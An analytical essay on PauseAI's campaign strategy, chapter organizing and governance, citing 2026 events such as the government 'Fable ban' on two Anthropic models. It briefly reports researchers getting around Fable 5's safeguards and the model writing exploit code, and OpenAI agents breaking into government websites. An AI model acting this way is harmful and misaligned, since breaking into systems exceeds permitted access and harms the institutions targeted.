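Da Rui and Fournes base their picture of a healthy movement on *Doing Democracy* (2001), in which the American activist and strategist Bill Moyer argued that a successful movement needs people in four roles. In their version, the Citizen role belongs to people who understand the danger and treat concern about it as normal, along with the experts and science communicators who inform them. The Reformer works inside institutions, as ControlAI and MIRI do. The Rebel forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI sees itself as the Change Agent, which organizes citizens and wins over the majority. Like Rebels,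 it holds protests, but da Rui and Fournes say it uses them to show how large and serious its constituency is.

Moyer distinguished between effective and ineffective ways of playing each role. His effective rebels use nonviolent direct action to draw public attention to a problem, while his ineffective ones are violent or hostile to authority in general. Da Rui and Fournes identify the Rebel with groups that build on general anti-AI feeling, and they worry about violence from those groups, so their Rebel looks mostly like Moyer's ineffective one. By Moyer's standard, PauseAI's marches are partly Rebel work, and activists who peacefully block an office door may be doing a job the movement needs.

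Moyer's timescale is also a poor fit. In his eight-stage model of a movement, winning over the majority and then changing policy could take many years after the event that first made the issue famous. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass in two to three years, because they think a dangerous system could arrive soon. They call his framework a practitioner's heuristic and "not a law", which is fair, because Moyer developed it largely from campaigns to change policy within one country, which did not need a rival power's agreement.

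Da Rui and Fournes take their idea of what impresses politicians from Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist who wrote about social movements from the eighteenth century onward. Tilly observed that movements try to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marchers can show worthiness by behaving soberly or bringing clergy, unity by carrying the same banners, numbers by filling a street, and commitment by turning out in bad weather. Da Rui and Fournes use the list to answer the worry that thousands of clumsy letters would persuade nobody. They reply that experts make the case and the letters show that voters care. Tilly did count messages from constituents as a display of numbers, so this use of his list is sound. But the list describes what movements do in public, and he did not claim that a movement that does all four will get its way.

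It can be hard for PauseAI to grow while also showing commitment and unity. Its tools let supporters email a representative in under a minute, which helps more people take part, but such a quick email shows little commitment. Growth can also make the movement less united. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter tries to focus on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists, so a politician may overestimate how much the members agree.

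### Pressure from outside the United States and China

One commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best thing anyone could be doing, but had not donated. Companies develop frontier AI in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI operates in neither country. (PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress, is a separate organization.) The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but said he had no evidence for the number and was not sure where to find any.

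Even if the guess is right, Australia would still be the better place to spend money on campaigning if persuading its government cost less than a third as much as persuading the American one. It might well cost that little, since the founding director, a maths teacher with no political connections, has met politicians, and one volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. But the ratio probably depends on who is US president. If the president rejects international rules altogether, pressure from the Australian government might achieve almost nothing for years.

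The founding director replied that every country has some influence on others, and that Australia gets on well with the United States and trades heavily with China. He had originally put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%, and recent events had raised his estimate, though it was still well below 50%. Another commenter suggested that countries outside the US-China rivalry, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore, could propose terms that neither superpower would have to present as a surrender. This seems the better reply, but it supports starting chapters in Asia, where PauseAI does not yet have an organized presence, more than it supports further growth in Europe.

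PauseAI also describes how the chip supply chain could be used to pause AI before there is a treaty. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that the whole AI industry would pause if any of the three stopped, so its volunteers could lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. Through ASML, Dutch voters would have a way to influence frontier AI that Australian voters lack.

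PauseAI overstates the effect, because developers could keep training on the chips they already own. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely on the United States for defence, so they would find it hard to defy Washington on this. PauseAI calls this a "unilateral" supply-chain pause, which is hard to reconcile with da Rui and Fournes's promise never to ask for a unilateral pause.

### The "Fable ban"

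In June 2026 the American government issued an order that took two frontier models offline, without any organized public demand for it. The CeSIA commenter called this "Fable ban" a counterexample to the idea that policymakers need strong incentives to act.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable when they found a way around its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), this discovery set off the government's crackdown "almost by accident".

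On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

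It is less clear that the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's research, agreed that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

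The government soon retreated, allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos in late June. By 1 July, Fable was available worldwide again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

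Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that they will not agree to a lasting international pause without one, because such a pause would constrain both a powerful industry and their own wish to be ahead. He added that when one executive can act overnight, another can reverse the action just as quickly. In this case the same administration undid most of its order in less than three weeks. The order had also restricted only who could use the models, and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

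The episode still supports the commenter's other point, that people with access to the White House may have far more leverage than a movement does. A warning from one well-connected company was enough to get the models taken offline three days after their release. Fournes agreed that pressure at the top is more effective when it works. But he argued that the top is hard to steer and that industry has already put far more money and access into steering it than campaigners could, so a small organization can add more by working on the neglected layers below. He wanted policy to depend less on "whoever has the president's ear that month". This division of effort is reasonable, provided that pressure from below eventually reaches the top.

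### Whether China would race on

China might refuse to sign a treaty meant to bind every country, or it might sign and cheat. Da Rui and Fournes reply that the claim that the AI race can't be stopped is partly self-fulfilling. American hawks ask whether people want China to win, they argue, so American companies speed up, and China speeds up in response.

Da Rui and Fournes cite a 2024 Chinese Communist Party document that called for oversight systems to keep AI safe, and a 2025 government framework that listed loss of control among the risks. Leading Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that Beijing was reportedly preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. The documents and signatures show that people in China take the danger seriously, but they require far less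 of the government than building the data centres would.

Their evidence about the Chinese public is weaker. They cite a poll in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They contrast this with a small exploratory study in which every Chinese respondent gave criminal misuse of AI the highest possible risk score, but people can fear criminal misuse and still want their country to build more AI.

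A deeper difficulty is that their theory relies on voters who write to a representative and remember the answer at the next election. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so this mechanism cannot work on one of the two governments whose signatures matter most. Da Rui and Fournes say that the opportunities and constraints for grassroots organizing differ between countries, but they do not explain what would replace elections in China. It is probably more realistic to hope that Chinese leaders decide for their own reasons that a verified pause is in their interest, and that campaigners elsewhere make it easier for other governments to reach an agreement with them.

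### The five conditions by November 2026

Elites moved some way towards PauseAI's position in the second half of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. This is a striking position for the heads of two leading AI companies, but coordinating the pace of progress falls well short of halting it under a treaty.

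Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the two main AI powers, agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is for urgent messages about AI incidents, but the two sides had still not settled the details when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. At that meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that AI had some bad elements and needed care, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow it.

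That week, at least, the American president rejected international control while Xi, the Chinese president, asked for cooperation. However, Xi did not propose a pause, and he may have found it easier to sound cooperative because the US was sure to refuse.

The most concrete result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The agreement limits military use of AI but does not restrict what companies train, so it does little to advance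 PauseAI's third condition.

A movement had many events it might have used. Besides the Fable ban, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja. These events may have helped to produce the incident channel, but they did not lead to treaty negotiations. The events of 2026 fit two explanations. Da Rui and Fournes would say that the organized public was still too small to ask for more. A sceptic could answer that governments respond to AI incidents with incident management, and would do the same if the movement were larger.

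PauseAI's French chapter tried to use the Shenzhen meeting. With Stop the AI Race, it called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Clubic reported that protests were also planned that day in Washington, New York, San Francisco, Boston, Montreal and Toronto.

Farmers had more obvious success in Shenzhen. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant in the city, told the newspaper that a deal on farm goods could help Trump at home because his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Farmers have a president who expects to lose votes if he neglects them, and da Rui and Fournes want the same for AI safety.

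## Starting a chapter and keeping it alive

In many countries, the constituency that da Rui and Fournes want has to start with people who have never met another volunteer. PauseAI has a fairly settled procedure for turning a single sign-up into a local group in one city and then, if enough people stay, a national chapter. Most of the steps are simple, but they tend to depend on one or two people with a lot of spare time, and some groups have closed when those people left.

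### From one volunteer to a local group

As PauseAI described the process in 2025, a newcomer signs up on its website or on Discord, and an automatic message goes to an onboarding team. Someone from the team arranges a one-to-one call and asks the newcomer to help an existing local group, start a new one or join an online team, which suits people with no group nearby. PauseAI has advertised three-month roles that take two to five hours a week, such as approaching podcast hosts on behalf of its chief executive or building parts of its website. A fixed term probably makes it easier for people to accept a role, and to stop without feeling that they have let anyone down.

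In its guide to starting a local group, PauseAI tells organizers to open a chat group on a locally popular app, post the link on Discord and find a partner. Its federation charter (PauseAI, 2026) also requires a new group to get approval from the country's chapter lead or PauseAI Global's organizing director before using PauseAI's resources or appearing on its website.

PauseAI recommends organizing with a partner because it is easier and more fun. A partner also makes the chapter more likely to survive. If each organizer has a 30% chance of dropping out within a year, a chapter with one organizer has a 30% chance of losing its whole leadership in that time. With two organizers who decide independently, the chance is 9%, and with three it is under 3%. Real organizers' decisions aren't fully independent, since two students may graduate in the same summer, but a second organizer still greatly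 reduces the risk.

The founder then writes a short campaign plan with numerical targets. In PauseAI's example, the founder wants members of the US Congress to support a treaty publicly, and aims for 10 newspaper articles or letters, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents. The guide focuses heavily on the US, so readers in other democracies have to find out for themselves how to get a meeting with a politician.

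PauseAI says the best volunteers are often people a chapter's founder already knows, and that every conversation or message to a potential volunteer should end with a specific request, such as coming to a meeting the next evening. Founders can also hand out leaflets and write to climate groups, trade unions and university lecturers. PauseAI's sample messages appeal to what the reader already cares about. The one for climate groups mentions the energy that training runs use. The one for lecturers describes PauseAI as working against "dangerous and unethical misuses" of AI and mentions neither extinction nor a treaty. Tailoring messages this way probably gets more replies, but it may also help explain why, as the founding director of PauseAI Australia observed, so many people join with other complaints about AI in mind.

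The chapter's founder meets each new member individually to find out what they enjoy and give them a specific job. The whole group meets for about an hour, anywhere from weekly to monthly, and at the end everyone says what they will do before the next meeting. PauseAI also recommends drinks, shared meals and game nights. It warns that a surprising number of new people give up if they can't find the right table inside a building.

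### How Germany starts a local group

The German chapter gives founders much more help. As da Rui and Fournes describe it, a local leader first emerges, either among the volunteers or after the chapter contacts people interested in effective altruism or AI safety. A volunteer who works full time on local groups plans the first event with the new group, travels to its city and helps it hand out leaflets and advertise online. After the event, the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter starts tracking its performance indicators in a table. The chapter offers meeting topics and activities to groups that want them, but many prefer to try their own ideas, and other groups can then copy the successful ones. If the leader has to leave, the national chapter is supposed to keep the group stable.

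This gives founders the most help where they have the least experience. A badly attended first event could easily be the last, and someone who has run several will know how to get people to come. The monthly call and the table should also let the chapter notice a group in trouble before it disappears.

The method's weak point is its reliance on one travelling volunteer. If each launch took a month of the volunteer's time, Germany could start only about twelve groups a year, and the launches would have to stop if the volunteer needed a paid job. Da Rui and Fournes do not say which indicators the chapter tracks, how many groups it has started this way or how many are still active, so it is hard to tell how much better the method works than leaving founders with the guide.

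The British chapter launches a group in a city only once there are enough enthusiastic volunteers. It then gives the group a few standard tasks, such as repeating a prepared talk on AI risk for different audiences and taking as many members as possible to meet their local politician. This approach needs less travel, but it doesn't do much for a town with one keen volunteer.

### Becoming a national chapter

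Founders of a national chapter used to begin by posting their plans on Discord. In an earlier version of its instructions, PauseAI told them to contact an "Oversight team" at PauseAI Global and then produce a logo, leaflets, social media accounts and perhaps a website. By early 2026, PauseAI had divided the work into three phases. In the first, the founders email Fournes, and PauseAI Global meets with them, contacts everyone in their country who has signed up, and helps them build a team. The team discusses why the issue matters in their country, what might get in the way and where they want to be in a year. In the second phase they set up their materials and accounts, and in the third they recruit and plan their first month of activities. Contacting everyone who has signed up is probably the most useful step, because isolated volunteers have no other easy way to find one another.

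To count as a chapter, a group needs a national lead and a communications lead, and it has to sign a memorandum of understanding. PauseAI then sets monthly targets. The leaders hold a planning meeting and also meet with the organizing director. The chapter aims for at least 5 new sign-ups if it has up to 20 active volunteers, 10 if it has up to 50, and 20 if it is larger. It also collects 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement, holds a social event and carries out one campaign action, such as a stall or a meeting with an official's staff. It publishes at least three or four social media posts a week and stays in touch with journalists. Every three months it also holds a public protest.

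This is a lot for three people with jobs, and PauseAI accepts that not every chapter will manage all of it. People who don't want the obligations can remain an informal community. If a chapter misses the targets for three months without explanation, the organizing director contacts it, and the chapter either gets help or becomes an informal community again.

The targets mostly measure activity, so a chapter could meet nearly all of them with one hardworking leader and many sign-ups who never come back. PauseAI asks chapters to collect information every quarter about their volunteers and the people those volunteers know, but no target counts volunteers who have learned to lead. This is strange because da Rui and Fournes expect most of PauseAI's growth to come from such people.

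### Organizers who train organizers

Da Rui and Fournes call their method "recursive organizing". A chapter lead teaches other volunteers to do the work and helps the best of them to lead, who then do the same for others. This lets PauseAI grow without hiring every organizer. Da Rui and Fournes trace the idea to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

The number of organizers multiplies only if each one trains, on average, more than one other before leaving. If the average is two, ten organizers produce twenty, who produce forty. If it is below one, the movement shrinks unless enough new founders come forward on their own. Da Rui and Fournes give examples of volunteers who trained others, but no average. They acknowledge that this kind of growth slows as fewer willing people remain to recruit, but think PauseAI is far from that point.

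Da Rui and Fournes cite research on what makes people join a movement and what makes them capable of running it. For the second, they rely on *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) by the political scientist Hahrie Han, who compared local branches of American associations. Han distinguished mobilizing, which gets many people to do something once, from organizing, which develops their ability to lead. Da Rui and Fournes cite her for the view that organizing can build deeper and longer-lasting power. But Han found that the most active branches did both, so her work doesn't justify neglecting quick actions such as PauseAI's one-minute emails.

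A 1980 article by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson showed that movements recruit largely through existing relationships. Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer found something similar for dangerous activism. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to register black voters in Mississippi. McAdam compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have been activists before.

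Friends can also keep people from joining. In a later article, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen argued that joining depends on the balance between ties that encourage it and ties that discourage it. Da Rui and Fournes give the example of colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. A local group can shift the balance by giving people a place where worrying about AI is normal. Da Rui and Fournes also cite Damon Centola, a sociologist who found that behaviour that is controversial or requires sacrifice spreads best when people see several of their own contacts adopt it, whereas news can spread through a single acquaintance.

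PauseAI's *Growth Strategy* also concludes that movements mostly grow through face-to-face contact. This is well supported for movements that already have members in many social circles, but it is less clear how a new one gets that far. A software developer who commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay had learned about the danger from podcasts. In January 2026 he saw a video of a talk, joined PauseAI's Discord server and signed up for its next conference, where he met people who shared his worry in person for the first time. He then quit his job and began volunteering full time in March. No friend recruited him, although meeting other volunteers seems to have made him commit. Snow and his colleagues found a similar exception in the Hare Krishna movement, which recruited mostly strangers in public places. PauseAI may need broadcasts to find the first few people in a country and personal ties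 to recruit the rest.

### PauseCon

The video that brought in the software developer was of a talk by Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, at the first PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference. The British chapter organized the conference in London in June 2025 on behalf of PauseAI Global. About 60 volunteers came for training in community building, social media and digital organizing. (The event page, PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025*, lists 96 attendees, perhaps because the event ended with a public protest.) The organizers also used the visitors to help the London chapter. *PauseCon London 2025*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions plans to hand out leaflets and recruit while so many volunteers were in one place.

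The British chapter says the Germans went home with renewed purpose and then organized their statement by professors. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, decided to start and fund a second conference.

That conference, PauseCon Brussels, ran from 21 to 23 February 2026 and drew about 80 people from 15 countries. According to PauseAI, volunteers attended workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organizing, made their own placards and heard a keynote by Stuart Russell. The programme also included the conference in the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium and launched what they call the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia. Others started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk, and PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organizer. The leader of the Spanish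 chapter also attended.

That is a good result for one long weekend, though the conference probably wasn't the only cause. People who will travel to another country for training are already unusually committed, and some of them might have founded something anyway. PauseAI could check this using its third conference, held in London from 5 to 7 September 2026. PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees, free accommodation for up to 70 people and a waiting list. In a year's time, PauseAI could ask the people on the waiting list what they had started and compare their answers with those of people who got a place.

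The third conference put more emphasis on what organizers would do after it. In *PauseCon London ’26*, PauseAI said it wanted them to go home able to build local groups and run campaigns. Participants practised canvassing as well as hearing talks. PauseAI US scheduled its own PauseCon in Washington for April 2026. According to *PauseCon US*, the event would focus on lobbying and include visits to congressional offices.

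### Britain: from one organizer to a debate in Parliament

In the spring of 2025 Joseph Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK, which he had been running largely by himself. Its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A year later Matilda da Rui had joined him as deputy director and second senior organizer, and several volunteers had taken on substantial responsibilities and were starting groups in other cities. PauseAI Global had paid for the staff.

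The chapter's best-known work that year was a campaign over a promise Google had broken. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google signed voluntary commitments on testing frontier models and being open about the results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* says that safety experts looked for the promised testing report and found none. Participants at the first PauseCon protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, PauseAI UK followed up with an open letter to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which more than 60 British politicians signed.

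TIME's report on the letter established that Google DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks its letter was at least part of the reason. This is possible, since the letter embarrassed the company over this kind of testing. But the only evidence is the timing, and Google may have had other reasons.

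The chapter then kept going back to Parliament. In October it screened a documentary there about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It also proposed and helped organize a debate on AI safety, held in December in Westminster Hall, where members of Parliament discuss subjects without voting on laws. It sent every member a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several speakers had signed the August letter. By the spring of 2026, the chapter was proposing amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one that would create a way to tell the AI Security Institute about attacks that use AI in new ways.

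This is impressive for such a small organization, and moving from signing a letter to giving a speech and perhaps sponsoring an amendment is a sensible progression. But the letter asked a company to keep its word, which is much easier to support than a halt to training. Most of this work also came before the chapter could put large numbers of people on the streets. A few capable organizers got politicians to take fairly low-risk steps without a large constituency behind them. The British results don't show whether politicians would take a bigger political risk, such as backing a pause against the wishes of their own party, which is the question da Rui and Fournes's theory is about.

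One of PauseAI UK's long-term ambitions is to have 20 volunteers in each parliamentary constituency who are ready to email their MP and attend meetings together. The UK has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers.

To coordinate them, the chapter built an online platform called Catalyse. Volunteers use it to start or join projects, such as a local event or a visit to a politician. They claim defined tasks and record their progress, so someone with a free evening can see what needs doing without asking an organizer. The record should also help when somebody leaves, since a successor can see how far a project has got. Da Rui and Fournes are considering Catalyse for the whole federation.

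Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of the chapter's committed volunteers, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold. She has handed out leaflets, organized media campaigns and given public talks. She also helped arrange an emergency protest in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Rehman believes extinction could come within two years, and says she cries about it a few times a week. People who feel like this will do a lot of work, but a chapter that relies on them also has to worry about them becoming exhausted.

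### Australia: the six-hour email

PauseAI Australia began with less experience and almost no paid organizers. One of its four founders, who works in IT automation, had never done any advocacy and felt unsuited to it. This volunteer spent about six hours writing the first email to a politician. At the first meeting, a staff member began by explaining that AI was not their politician's department and that they could do nothing about it. The staff member also said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer wondered why the office had agreed to meet, and left confused and demoralized.

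The chapter has since made both steps much easier. Volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies they get, and the organizers tell them that contacting the politician at all matters more than the wording. An experienced volunteer can join a first meeting or talk it through afterwards. Volunteers in any state who don't feel up to a meeting can ask someone else to go. The Tasmanian volunteer whose single letter led to a meeting offer asked the founding director to attend instead.

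Sending a substitute is probably better than declining the meeting, but it weakens the message that a voter in the constituency cares. It also gives more work to the people who already do the most, whereas a volunteer who accompanies an experienced colleague can learn to lead the next meeting. In mid-2026 the chapter was still working out how to measure which of its activities were effective.

The Australian chapter also benefits from other chapters. An Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors that would account for how much a company contributes to catastrophic risk. One of the directors raised the idea at a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, someone from another chapter who had worked on climate change warned that companies could set up a sham scheme of their own, and gave examples from greenwashing. A small chapter could have spent months on the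 idea before discovering this problem.

### How chapters fail

Da Rui and Fournes compare the early growth of chapters to a random walk, because small accidents had large effects. Sometimes a group ended because its one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. Outsiders may see only that meetings stop and emails go unanswered, and under PauseAI's rules three months can pass before PauseAI Global has to ask why. PauseAI requires chapters to fill two leading roles but lets one person hold several, so a chapter can meet the requirement and still depend entirely on one volunteer.

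Da Rui and Fournes recall that when some chapters had already met politicians, volunteers in newer chapters still felt awkward talking to their own families about AI risk. Inexperienced volunteers may put off the first email or, as happened in Australia, leave the first meeting wanting to give up. Templates help, and so does having company.

In its guide, PauseAI also describes groups that attract plenty of people but get little done. Meetings produce ideas, nobody takes responsibility for them, and volunteers gradually lose interest. PauseAI recommends giving each person a specific task they enjoy, checking on them between meetings and recruiting all year, since some will leave anyway. PauseAI Global had a similar problem with its first team retreat, which produced no clear results. It now tries to decide beforehand what an event should achieve.

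Too many newcomers can be as hard to handle as too few. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and da Rui and Fournes said volunteers were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, though some chapters had room. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. A half-hour introductory call with each person who signed up that week would take about 340 hours in total, more than eight people's full working week. Da Rui and Fournes want to be ready for this kind of sudden opening, but the onboarding procedure was not designed for it.

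People who wait too long for an answer tend to leave. *Best way to start a local group*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a would-be founder who still had no reply more than a month after applying. The applicant had applied to PauseAI US, confusing it with PauseAI, but the delay would have the same effect in either organization. The applicant felt motivated but thought most of that energy was going to waste, and organized a coffee meetup instead.

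A lack of money makes some of these problems worse. Vael Gates, who founded another grassroots group, Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that organizations short of money can get used to thinking small and then miss chances to do something ambitious. A chapter that can't count on paying an organizer next year will hesitate to open groups that need an organizer.

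A failed chapter can also be hard to spot in PauseAI's own figures. In late 2025, PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced new groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India, bringing the total to 15. A few weeks later, PauseAI named chapter leaders for other countries but not for India, and by mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had not yet built an organized presence in Asia. The Indian group had either faded or never been much more than an announcement.

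## Deciding who decides: leadership, charter and local autonomy

Until December 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction. A different subset attended each meeting, and most of the coordination happened on Discord. A chief executive and two other directors now run PauseAI Global under a board. Since March 2026, a federation charter has set out chapters' obligations to the centre and what they decide for themselves. It is now much easier to tell who is responsible for a decision, but less clear what volunteers or chapters can do if they think it is wrong.

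### From twenty people to three directors

Irregular attendance alone must have made it hard for the old team to settle anything. If each of twenty people came to half the meetings at random, about ten would attend any one meeting, and only about five of those would be at the next. The team could reverse a decision just because different people had turned up. A volunteer who wanted to know what the team had decided would have had to search a chat server or ask someone who was there.

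Supporters outside the team still had little say. In September 2025, after more than 700 people had signed its public statement, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" because some people felt it implied a short pause. PauseAI called the change minor and told signatories in its newsletter that they could email to withdraw their names. The meaning hardly changed, since the pause had always been open-ended, but signatories who missed the newsletter were now backing wording they had not seen.

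In the same newsletter, PauseAI announced a grant and four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager and leads for the British and French chapters. Fournes took over as chief executive three months later. He had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years as a full-time, unpaid volunteer, mostly building the French chapter.

An executive team of paid staff now makes PauseAI's decisions. Fournes is responsible for strategy, the budget and major outside relationships. Irina Tavera, the organizing director, supports chapters and runs campaigns, and Jonathan Moody, the communications director, handles messaging and the press. PauseAI still had no policy director in mid-2026.

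The team records who made each significant decision, when and why, and treats anything unwritten as if it does not exist. This should fix many of the problems with the old meetings. However, the records are in an internal workspace, so outsiders can't use them to check how the leaders reached a decision.

### Who can remove the leaders

PauseAI Global is a foundation under Dutch law, so it has no members in the legal sense. PauseAI was using the word loosely when it claimed over 600 members in September 2025. The members of a Dutch association normally elect its board at a general meeting. A foundation's articles must instead set out how board members are appointed and dismissed, and in many foundations the sitting board chooses its own successors.

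PauseAI's three-member board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, and stays out of daily work. Boards usually also hire and dismiss the chief executive, but PauseAI does not list this among its board's powers. It also does not explain on its public pages who appointed the board members or how long they serve.

Experienced volunteers can join an advisory council by invitation only. The council meets monthly and follows the principle of "disagree and commit", which means members can argue against a proposal but respect the executive team's decision once it is made. Chapter leads also meet monthly, and the executive team consults them on campaign themes. PauseAI mentions no vote for volunteers or chapters. A chapter lead who thinks Fournes is making a serious mistake can argue with him, use the anonymous feedback form, approach a board member or leave.

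A foundation could give its chapters a vote. Greenpeace International is also a Dutch foundation that licenses its name to national organizations, whose representatives elect its board. Voting by individual supporters would be riskier for PauseAI. In the week of Coxon's warning, more people signed up than PauseAI had claimed as members a year earlier, so newcomers could have become the majority within a week. Voting by chapter would avoid that problem, although a chapter with three active volunteers might count as much as the French one, which has more than a hundred paying members.

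### What a chapter must accept and what it decides

PauseAI promises in its charter to respect the "sovereignty" of chapters. It recognizes a group as a chapter once the group can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and consistently meet PauseAI's standards. Chapters get more support than local groups and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

As da Rui and Fournes explain, every chapter adopts PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter can add to these documents but not contradict them. For example, the German chapter's statement on red lines added a policy without replacing the call for a treaty. A campaign for Germany to pause by itself would presumably break the rule.

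Chapters decide most other things, including which events to organize, which politicians to lobby and how to raise money. PauseAI supplies shared services such as sign-up and onboarding, and chapters can apply to it for small grants. In return, PauseAI Global expects chapters to send it notes from their planning meetings.

A chapter's freedom also depends on who pays its director. PauseAI Global employs the directors of some chapters it considers strategically important, and Tavera manages them. Other chapter leads are volunteers or work for their own chapter. Directors on Global's payroll have a reason to listen to Global, even where the charter gives their chapters sovereignty.

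### Taking the name away

PauseAI Global's main sanction against a chapter that abandoned the shared positions would be to revoke its brand licence, which lets it use the PauseAI name. Global could also stop listing the chapter on its website, refuse it grants and send new volunteers elsewhere. Da Rui and Fournes do not set out the grounds for revoking a licence, how much notice a chapter would get or whether it could appeal.

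Global also wants to control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it can withdraw those too. This transfer was unfinished in mid-2026. Until it is finished, a chapter that lost its licence might keep its website, followers and mailing list. Global might then have to go to court to stop the chapter using the name, and Global's chances would depend partly on whether it had a registered trademark in that country.

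Even a successful revocation would not give Global the chapter's volunteers, bank account or contacts in parliament. The threat of revocation is also weakest against large chapters, where a dispute would do the most damage. The French chapter has its own paid staff and opened ten local groups between December and mid-2026, so it could probably carry on under another name. A new chapter funded by small grants could not, but it would also be less able to change the movement's direction. The licence should work well against a small group that goes badly wrong, and less well when Global and a large chapter disagree and both have a reasonable case.

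### A request for a national interview

PauseAI's rules for handling press requests show how control works day to day. Local groups send requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important or national requests go on to the communications director.

Suppose a group in Leipzig runs a stall about AI and jobs, and a national television reporter asks one of the volunteers for an interview that evening. The volunteer tells PauseAI Germany, which tells Moody. (A request from a Leipzig newspaper would stop at PauseAI Germany.) Moody needs someone who speaks German, knows PauseAI's demand well and is free within hours, so he would probably hand the request back to the German team. Whoever appears can talk about German jobs and politicians in their own words, but has to keep to the shared positions. For example, if the reporter asks whether Germany should stop training models on its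 own, they have to answer that PauseAI wants a treaty.

Involving Moody makes sense when a reporter is hostile or asking about violence, because one careless sentence could hurt every chapter. For a routine interview it mostly causes delay, and a reporter on a deadline may call someone else. The rule is also unclear, because PauseAI's page for national groups lists national media outreach as the chapter's own job. PauseAI Germany could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

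### The code of conduct

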